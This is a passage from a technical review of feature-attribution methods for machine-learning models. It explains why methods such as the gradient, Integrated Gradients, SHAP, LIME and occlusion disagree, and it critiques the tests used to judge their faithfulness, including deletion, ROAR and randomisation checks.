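Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and stronger still on text. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is partly because more features allow more orderings, which would lower rank agreement even if the methods were equally similar in every other way. The image results suggest that feature size also matters, but the patch and pixel comparisons involve different methods, so they don't isolate its effect.

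These disagreements are a practical problem. Of the 25 interviewees, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners said which of two attributions for a COMPAS prediction they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or how recently it was published (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing an attribution because it matches intuition favors plausibility over faithfulness.

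The study found that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements between methods, but this figure is based on only 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### Different questions

On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement across the two pairs was poor. The pairs disagree because the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. The same pattern appeared for logistic regression and neural networks, so even a simple model can produce it.

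Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, divide the methods into four groups according to what they measure:

- Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure sensitivity.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input and LRP, estimate contributions from a baseline built into the method, usually zero.
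- Reference-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, let the analyst choose the baseline.
- Shapley-based methods for neural networks, such as Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, average over many baselines drawn from the data.

They illustrate the groups with a network trained on 2,000 simulated cases of

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

Here X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed around 0 and 2, X₃ is spread evenly from −1 to 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. Since we know the formula, we can work out what each method would give if the network had learned it perfectly. For the input (0.5, 2, 1.2, 1), the attributions are:

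| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 2 | 2.88 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.6 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.6 |

X₂, X₃ and X₄ each rank first under at least one method. The features are independent and don't interact, and the model is perfect, so the disagreement comes entirely from differences in what the methods measure.

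A method can do badly on one of these questions and well on another. In one simulation, Koenen and Wright generated twenty features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those ten had the largest attributions. The gradient identified the ten almost perfectly when the effects were linear, although it had failed to recover the size of each feature's effect on individual predictions. Methods with a single mean baseline had recovered the effects well but were noticeably worse at finding the ten features. These methods give a feature close to its mean a small contribution even if the network relies on it heavily, as happens with X₂ in the table.

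### Baselines

The baseline alone can reverse a ranking. In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives the following attributions when we use the same baseline value for all three features:

| Baseline value | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

The order reverses at a baseline of about 0.21. At 0.5, the baseline applicant's two guarantors already cover the whole loan, so moving to full promises doesn't change the prediction. Income therefore gets all the credit, which restores the gradient's order. Every row is correct, but each compares the applicant with a different person.

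Sarpong and Commey also cite Sturmfels and colleagues' finding that switching between a zero baseline and a mean baseline can reverse the signs of most features' attributions for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey consider this a failure only when researchers don't state the baseline or when they present the attribution as the only correct one. That seems fair, but it leaves room for abuse. Koenen and Wright point out that someone could choose a baseline to make a favoured feature look important or to hide a troublesome one.

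Gradient times input has an easily overlooked baseline of zero, and the meaning of zero depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Standardising a feature (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) makes zero correspond to its mean. In the simulated regression, gradient times input gives X₂ = 2 a score of 2 on the raw data and 0 on the standardised data. Koenen and Wright found that most methods outside the prediction-sensitive group agreed fairly well on standardised data.

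They conclude that disagreement mostly reflects how the methods measure effects, especially the baselines they use, and doesn't mean that some explanations are much worse than others. They used a different kind of comparison, correlating each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test inputs. With standardised data, the reference-based and Shapley-based methods all correlated strongly with the truth. When they repeated the COMPAS comparison, the methods again ranked the features of individual defendants differently, but most of the methods for estimating contributions correlated well feature by feature.

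The two results are compatible. In a model without interactions, changing the baseline adds the same constant to all of a feature's scores, which leaves their correlation across inputs unchanged but can change the feature's rank for each input. Koenen and Wright's measure therefore removes the main effect of the baseline by design. This helps explain the disagreement, but a defendant who wants to know the main reason for her own score still gets different answers. Koenen and Wright also leave interactions and correlated features out of their simulations, so the simulations can't show how much disagreement those cause.

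### Neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight attribution methods all approximate the model with a linear function over some set of inputs, called a neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear function has to match the model's slopes or its outputs.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Matches |
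|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input and its immediate surroundings | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | Gaussian noise around the input | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | the line from zero to the input | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the end of that line, at the input | slopes |
| Occlusion | the input with one feature removed | outputs |
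| LIME | masked inputs, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | masked inputs, with Shapley weights | outputs |

Methods that match slopes choose the linear function whose slopes w minimise the average of ‖∇f − w‖² over the neighbourhood. A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so the best w is the mean gradient. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise gives SmoothGrad, and averaging it along the line gives the slopes that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the features' values. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM don't fit the framework.

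In the running example, we can use the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline to predict how the score would change, then compare each prediction with the actual change in the model's score.

| Change to the applicant | Actual change | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income falls to 0.9 | −0.057 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Both promises fall to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| All three fall to 0 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

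The gradient is better for small changes to the input, while Integrated Gradients gives the exact change in output when the input is set to zero. Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear function fits the model on one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. They prove this by finding an input where the fit is poor and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it.

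The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but the inputs in it may not matter to anyone. For a linear model, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. In practice, the theorem implies that asking for the best attribution makes sense only after one has said which inputs it should describe.

Han and colleagues also propose choosing between methods by testing whether they can recover the model when it is linear. This test favours sensitivities, although it sounds neutral. Recovering the investment model means finding the coefficients 1.05 and 10, which don't show where the investor's $115,000 came from.

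### Interactions and dependent features

Two methods can use the same baseline and the same replacement for missing features and still divide an interaction differently. Starting from an applicant with nothing, either guarantor alone adds 1 to the score, and both together also add 1. Their separate effects sum to 2, so the interaction is −1. The methods differ in how much of it they deduct from each guarantor:

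| Calculation | Deducted from each guarantor | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Add the guarantor to an empty application | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |

Income scores 0.3 in every case because it doesn't interact with anything. It ranks first under occlusion and last under the other two.

*GRANITE* (2026) bases its definition of disagreement on this distinction. Once the analyst has chosen between local and global explanations, and between scoring single features and scoring groups, two explanations disagree only if they handle missing features or interactions differently. The method then looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. In the running example, if the two promises add up to less than the whole loan, the score is a + b + 0.3c², and the three calculations give the same result. A lender could therefore report one attribution for those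 applicants and a warning for the rest.

Dependence between features causes methods to disagree even without interactions, because the attributions then depend on which kind of replacement is used, as they did for the applicant's tax bill. *GRANITE* finds the same kind of disagreement for a feature that enters its example model linearly. According to Sarpong and Commey, when two features are perfectly correlated, the Shapley values from the two kinds of replacement can differ by any factor. They add that correlated features are common in credit scoring, where age, length of employment and account balance tend to rise together.

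### Settings and sampling error

A single method can also give different attributions for the same prediction when its settings change. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 photographs. They used two ordinary image classifiers and two robust ones, which were trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels.

Patch size was a particular problem for occlusion. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank heatmap because they never hid enough of the ball to change the prediction. For a ball 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area spread well beyond the ball. A suitable patch size therefore depends on the size of the relevant object, which an analyst usually doesn't know in advance. Even changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel barely altered the heatmap but changed its accuracy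 at locating objects by about 10%.

LIME's maps changed when only the random seed changed. This is sampling error, which drawing more masks reduces. Other settings change the quantity that the method estimates, so drawing more masks doesn't remove their effect. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, changing the number of patches that LIME divides an image into had a far larger effect than changing the seed, with a standard deviation about 130 times as large for one accuracy score.

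Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. They increased the number of samples until the attributions stabilized, and on COMPAS they used all 128 combinations of features, which gives exact Shapley values. Sampling error may matter more for the news classifier, where they ran KernelSHAP with 500 samples on sentences averaging about 44 words.

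The model affects how much the settings matter. Across the four settings in Bansal and colleagues' comparison, attribution accuracy scores varied 2.4 times as much for the ordinary classifiers as for the robust ones. With LIME or occlusion, however, the robust classifiers' heatmaps were not consistently more stable, perhaps because these classifiers had learned to withstand small pixel changes but not missing patches. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) draws the general conclusion in its title, citing a chest X-ray study in which a method's repeatability depended on the network.

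### When disagreement reveals something about the model

Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the rule for missing features), a baseline, a path and a distribution of perturbed inputs. If they don't, the disagreement reflects those choices. On this view, a conflict between the gradient and KernelSHAP is unsurprising, because they calculate different quantities.

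This is a useful warning against reading every conflict as evidence that the model is unstable or that one method is broken, but it is too strong if taken literally. Two methods that shared every choice would usually be the same method, and their results would differ only by sampling error. A disagreement between methods that differ in one known way can reveal a good deal about the model.

Suppose we move only b's baseline in the running example, from 0 to 1. The Integrated Gradients score for a falls from 0.5 to 0, because guarantor b now covers the loan all along the path. In a model that adds up separate effects, a's score would depend only on a's own value and baseline, so the change proves that a interacts with b. Occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline would be equal if there were no interactions, so a difference between them also proves that some features interact.

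Moving a feature's own baseline can reveal curvature. The ratio of income's score to its distance from the baseline is 0.3 with a baseline of 0 and 0.45 with a baseline of 0.5, and it approaches the gradient of 0.6 as the baseline approaches the input. In a linear model, this ratio would stay the same. When we move all three baselines together, the ratio for each guarantor falls from 0.5 to 0, which shows that their effect has saturated. Attributions from several baselines can therefore distinguish the guarantors from an irrelevant feature such as the applicant's shoe size, while the gradient can't because it is zero for both.

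*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports using more than one attribution. It argues that a single attribution at one input reveals nothing definite about a model unless we can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. It leaves open whether richer explanations would be good enough for auditing. The test with several baselines can still miss the saturation. If every baseline we tried had two guarantors who already covered the loan, the guarantors would score zero each time.

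Agreement therefore isn't proof of correctness. The gradient, gradient times input, occlusion and LRP all give the guarantors zero, so a lender who took a vote among them would conclude that the guarantors contributed nothing. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, likewise warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong, though it treats strong disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement can also come from processing that has little to do with the model. Bansal and colleagues found that the more samples SmoothGrad used on an ordinary classifier, the more its maps resembled the plain gradient of a robust one, although the two classifiers were quite different.

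### Disagreement between equally good models

The same method can also give different attributions for two models whose predictions match. Suppose again that the two guarantors are spouses who always promise the same share. One lender's model uses min(1, a + b) and another's uses min(1, 2a), with the same income term, so they give every couple in the records the same score. From a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) for the first model and (1, 0, 0.3) for the second. Both attributions are faithful, because the second model ignores b.

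Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared the models' Shapley values only on inputs where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

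The study compared boosted trees and logistic regression on 200 people in a census dataset for whom both models made the same income prediction. The models' top three features differed for all but one person. The trees consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression on education, sex and age. A fairness auditor could reach a very different view depending on which model's attributions they saw.

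Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, but the data support a weaker claim. The study counted models as equivalent if they chose the same class, even if one gave that class a probability of 51% and the other 99%. It also computed Shapley values exactly for trees but estimated them for logistic regression, using KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples. That is few samples for up to 856 features, so some of the gap may be sampling error. When the study used LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, which Thackshanaramana attributes to LIME's own linear approximation.

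A further experiment aimed to rule out randomness in training. Two runs of XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with different random seeds agreed perfectly, whereas XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness, so the two runs probably produced the same model. Neural networks give a less tidy picture:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
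|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 |

Two neural networks disagreed almost as much as models of different types, so the type of model is clearly not the main cause of disagreement for neural networks. Retraining matters nearly as much, as it did for the image classifiers that Woerl and colleagues trained thirty times.

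According to a theorem in the study, the gap between model types persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains interactions and vanishes if it contains none. The second half can't be right in general. If the outcome depends on x₁² with no interactions, and x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear model gives x₁ a coefficient of about zero, while a tree can learn the curve.

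*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that models also disagree when a label has no dominant feature, because different families of classifier then rely on different, somewhat arbitrary subsets of the features. This fits the two spouses, whose promises carry the same information, so a model can use either or both.

Disagreement between models matters to someone who wants to learn which features predict repayment, but it needn't worry someone auditing the one model that a bank uses. Thackshanaramana proposes measuring agreement for each prediction by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models' attributions. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's attribution agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. A high score means that another model is likely to give a similar attribution. We can't infer from it whether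 another attribution method would too, because the comparison used Shapley values for every model.

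## Comparing methods when the right answer is unknown

When two methods rank a real network's features differently, nobody has the correct attribution to check them against. Researchers instead test what should happen if an attribution is right. For example, removing the highest-ranked features should change the prediction a lot, and scrambling the network's weights should change the attribution. The design choices in these tests often favour one method over another.

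### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest attribution, and runs the model after each replacement. If the attribution has found what the prediction depends on, the output should fall quickly. The score is

Deletion(x) = Σᵢ f(x with its i highest-ranked features replaced), for i = 1 to d

and lower is better. An insertion test starts from an input made up entirely of replacement values, restores the features in the same order and adds up the outputs, so higher is better.

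Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used an early version that perturbs an image region by region. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in output over the first L steps, averaged again over many images:

AOPC = average of (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x) − f(x after k steps)), for k = 0 to L

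One comparison covered gradient sensitivity, LRP and deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's layers in reverse. The sensitivity and deconvolution maps were much noisier than LRP's and less suitable for finding the most important regions. But the test wiped out whole regions, which is a large change, so it suits a method that estimates contributions better than one that measures sensitivity.

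In the running example, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.6), so income is removed first and then the guarantors. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), so the guarantors are removed first. The table shows the lender's score after each removal, first with 0 as the replacement value and then with 0.5.

| Features removed | Gradient, 0 | Integrated Gradients, 0 | Gradient, 0.5 | Integrated Gradients, 0.5 |
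|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| one | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.075 | 1.3 |
| two | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.075 | 1.3 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| Deletion score | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.225 | 3.675 |

When removed features are set to 0, the gradient scores better after one removal and Integrated Gradients scores better after two. Integrated Gradients has the better total, but an analyst who stopped after removing one feature would prefer the gradient.

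Deletion and insertion can also favour opposite orders. With 0 as the replacement, the order guarantor, income, guarantor gives an insertion score of 1 + 1.3 + 1.3 = 3.6, the highest possible, but a deletion score of 1.3 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.3, the worst possible. This happens because the second guarantor adds nothing once the first is present, so removing one doesn't lower the output until the other is removed too.

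### How the replacement value picks the winner

With 0.5 as the replacement, the gradient's order is no worse at any step, because the guarantors still cover the loan and only income matters. Integrated Gradients would also have put income first if its baseline had been 0.5. A deletion test therefore tends to score methods higher when they use the same replacement value as the test.

The replacement can also determine whether sensitivities or contributions score better on the test. In the investment model, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, setting an investment to zero removes its whole contribution, so the best deletion order ranks the investments by contribution. If we instead subtract a random amount between $0 and $1 from each investment, the average loss is about 50 cents for x₁ and $5 for x₂, so the best order ranks them by sensitivity.

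Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, state this result for linear models in general. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal when zero is the replacement, and the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the replacement is random noise. (Their proof for noise has a sign error. It adds noise that averages 0.5, which would reverse the best order, but subtracting the noise repairs the result.)

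They found the same dependence in the image classifier ResNet-50, using more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacements, including black pixels, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the replacement, and it was just as unreliable for a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were much more stable for ResNet-50, but on average 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images. An insertion test starts with an entirely artificial image, so it favours whichever method most quickly restores something the network recognises. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, did not remove the dependence.

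Picard and colleagues want a replacement for removed pixels that takes away information without pushing the image off-distribution, but no existing replacement did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class for an image made only of replacement values. A generative model may put the evidence back, for example by replacing the snow that a network uses to recognise huskies with more snow.

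They compute their own replacement separately for each network by searching for an image x that minimises ‖h(x)‖², where h(x) is the list of activations just before the final layer. The search keeps the image's mix of coarse and fine detail the same as that of an average photograph. If h(x) = 0, the final layer's output depends only on its constants. This replacement removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct, and the search may not find the best image.

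Developers can also train a model to handle missing inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct text with randomly masked tokens. They argue that inputs with tokens removed are therefore in-distribution by construction. This is the developers' own claim, and the approach doesn't help with models trained without masks. Such training also wouldn't resolve the conflict between deletion and insertion for the two guarantors, because that conflict comes from the guarantors' interaction.

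### Infidelity and stability

Deletion uses only the order of the attributions. Infidelity also uses their sizes, by checking how well they predict the effect of random changes to the input:

Infidelity = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is the random change that we subtract from the input and φᵢ is feature i's attribution per unit of change. To test a contribution, we first divide it by the feature's distance from its baseline, which is 1 for all three features in the running example. Suppose each feature has an even chance of changing, either all the way to 0 or by only 0.1:

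| Method | Infidelity, changes to 0 | Infidelity, changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.22 | 0.000005 |
| Occlusion | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.125 | 0.003 |

Integrated Gradients is best for the large changes and worst for the small ones. The gradient beats occlusion for large changes because, when all three features go to 0, its overestimate for income partly offsets its failure to account for losing the guarantors. A least-squares fit to the perturbed outputs, much like LIME's, has the lowest possible infidelity, so which method scores best depends largely on the choice of perturbations.

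Stability tests compare the attributions of nearly identical inputs. Max-Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a small radius r, and Avg-Sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input:

Max-Sensitivity = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ over ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Local Lipschitz Estimate = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ over ‖δ‖ ≤ r

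Lower values count as better, which can penalise a correct attribution. If both guarantors raise their promises from 0.49 to 0.51 of the loan, the gradient changes from (1, 1, 0.6) to (0, 0, 0.6), which is 50 times the change in the input. The ratio for Integrated Gradients is 0.5. The gradient's jump is accurate, because extra cover stops mattering once the two promises together cover the loan. The metric also gives a perfect score to a method that returns the same heatmap for every image.

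### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests mix the effect of lost information with that of off-distribution images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with ROAR (remove and retrain). They remove the highest-ranked fraction t of the pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure

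Drop(t) = accuracy with all pixels − accuracy after removal and retraining

A larger drop in accuracy means a better attribution. The new network is trained on altered images, so they are no longer off-distribution for it. On artificial data with the informative features ranked last, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained. To allow for randomness in training, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each fraction of features removed, so the test takes a lot of computation.

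On several large image datasets, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. The exceptions were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients.

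A small drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the attribution was wrong about the original model, because retraining produces a different one. Suppose again that the guarantors are spouses who always promise the same share, and that the lender's model uses only a. An attribution that ranks a first is correct. But if we remove a and retrain, the new model can use b and predict just as well. Hooker and colleagues note that with fully redundant features, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information remains in the data, which may not reveal which features the original model used.

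Images have a lot of this redundancy, which probably explains why smooth heatmaps do well, since removing their top-ranked pixels removes whole areas at once. In the CIFAR-10 study, blurring one method's heatmaps improved its ROAR result to match those of two methods with naturally smooth maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a heatmap without using the model or the data often improved its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. They also found a consistent link between blurriness and good scores on three image datasets, and the same pattern in a related test, ROAD.

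### Randomising weights and labels

The randomisation checks set a lower bar, which is that an attribution should depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compute the attribution again. They do this for all the layers at once, for one layer after another until none of the training remains, and for single layers while the rest stay intact. In a second check, they train a copy of the network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original's. The tests score similarity as

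Similarity = s(φ for the original network, φ for the randomised network)

where s is a rank correlation or a measure that compares the two maps as pictures. High similarity counts against the method, because a map that doesn't change can't help anyone debug the network.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM both failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Both methods produced sharp maps that had done well on other measures, but unlike the plain gradient's maps, theirs didn't depend on the weights or the labels.

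Passing the randomisation test shows only that the attribution changes with the model, and random numbers also pass if the software draws new ones each time. Failing can be misleading too. Suppose we randomise the lender's coefficients and get 2·min(1, a + b) + 0.7c². The gradient changes from (0, 0, 0.6) to (0, 0, 1.4), and Integrated Gradients changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) to (1, 1, 0.7). Both attributions respond correctly, but both methods fail if we measure change by rank correlation, because the correlation between old and new is 1 for each.

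*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the data. If every image contains a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because there is only one thing to highlight. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Since both methods passed, this version of the check gives no reason to prefer the gradient. The original check still identifies maps that did not respond to the weights in the setting tested, but it isn't enough to judge a method in general.

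### Tests that disagree with one another

Sarpong and Commey observe that evaluations on the same benchmarks disagree about which method is most faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined how reliable the tests are, including whether a test ranks methods consistently from one image to the next and whether tests of the same property agree. They concluded that the tests were unreliable for the network they studied, and they recommend using several and examining how someone might trick each one.

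Stassin, Englebert and colleagues made a larger comparison, of 14 metrics, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They applied the metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummies (random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed bright blob in the centre of the image). They used two networks with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, for a total of three settings. For each pair of metrics, they computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of methods the two metrics put in the same order.

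| Metrics compared | Kendall's τ across the three settings |
|---|---|
| Two measures of how concentrated a heatmap is | 0.94 to 1.0 |
| Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity | 0.88 to 1.0 |
| Randomising the weights and switching to a random class | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| Any two faithfulness metrics | no pair significantly correlated in all three |

Researchers rely most on faithfulness metrics, such as deletion, but these agree least. With only twelve maps to rank, a moderate correlation can easily miss statistical significance, but the rankings also changed with the value used to replace deleted pixels. When pixels were deleted one at a time, some pairs of replacement values gave rankings with a τ below 0.2. The rankings were much more robust when 14-pixel patches were deleted, with every τ above 0.85.

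Some metrics also gave the dummies good scores. As expected, the fixed blob scored well on Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity, and random numbers did well when the researchers randomised the weights. The Local Lipschitz Estimate ranked the edge detector among the best methods. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies poorly, and with ResNet-50, both forms of deletion gave random numbers a good rank.

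Stassin and colleagues treat these results as failures of the metrics, which is mostly fair. The blob is weaker evidence of failure, because photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, where the blob may cover the pixels that matter. Random deletion may do well because scattered replacements quickly make a photograph unlike the images the network was trained on. The patch-based metric also shows that robustness to the replacement value isn't enough, since it was among the metrics that gave random numbers good scores.

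### Controlling how much text a test retains

For language models, some faithfulness tests remove tokens at random instead of in strict order. Each token's score sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the token's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures the distance Δ between the model's predictions before and after, using the Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities p and q:

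H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

Two scores follow, where Δ₀ is the distance when every token is zero:

Sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ when keeping tokens with probability sᵢ) / Δ₀

Comprehensiveness = (Δ when removing tokens with probability sᵢ) / Δ₀

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can improve its sufficiency by giving every token a high score, because the model then sees more of the text. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a sufficiency of only 0.089.

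They correct the scores by raising each one to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π and all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, across five datasets. No single method was clearly the best.

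The comprehensiveness results are harder to trust. Even after the correction, random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model, and beat two and tied with a third on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models. But they chose how many layers it uses by trying several values on the same metrics, and it only narrowly beat the runner-up, by 0.919 to 0.887 on one model and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The methods beat random scores mainly when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need that much context or because the methods misorder the top tokens.

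### Checking attributions against interventions

Researchers can also intervene on a language model's internal features and compare the effects with the attributions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They obtained 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, with few active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a film review's sentiment from these features, and used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to explain the probes. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

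For the nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the interventions:

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two correlations with size remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods can't substitute for a causal check. But the low correlations don't show that the attributions were unfaithful to the probe they explained, because the interventions measured GPT-2, which may use different features.

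Sampling error is another explanation for the signed correlations. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples of similar text, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is almost arbitrary. The linear probe's raw weights, which are sensitivities and don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.

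SHAP values for individual sentences predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did, though still weakly. Among active features, the mean correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averages. With the nonlinear probe, the averages predicted the size of the effect better than the individual values did, at 0.37 compared with 0.08.

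Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They then measured how often an attribution ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not, where 50% is chance. SHAP did so 79% of the time when they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, but 52% of the time when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that deleting a word turns off the features it had activated, and a feature that is off is usually close to its baseline, so it gets little credit.

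## Comparing methods when the right answer is known

Researchers can also set up cases where they know the answer in advance. They can simulate data from a known formula and train a model on it, write a model's rule by hand, or plant a cue in the training data that gives away the label. The known answer differs from case to case and isn't always what an attribution is supposed to describe.

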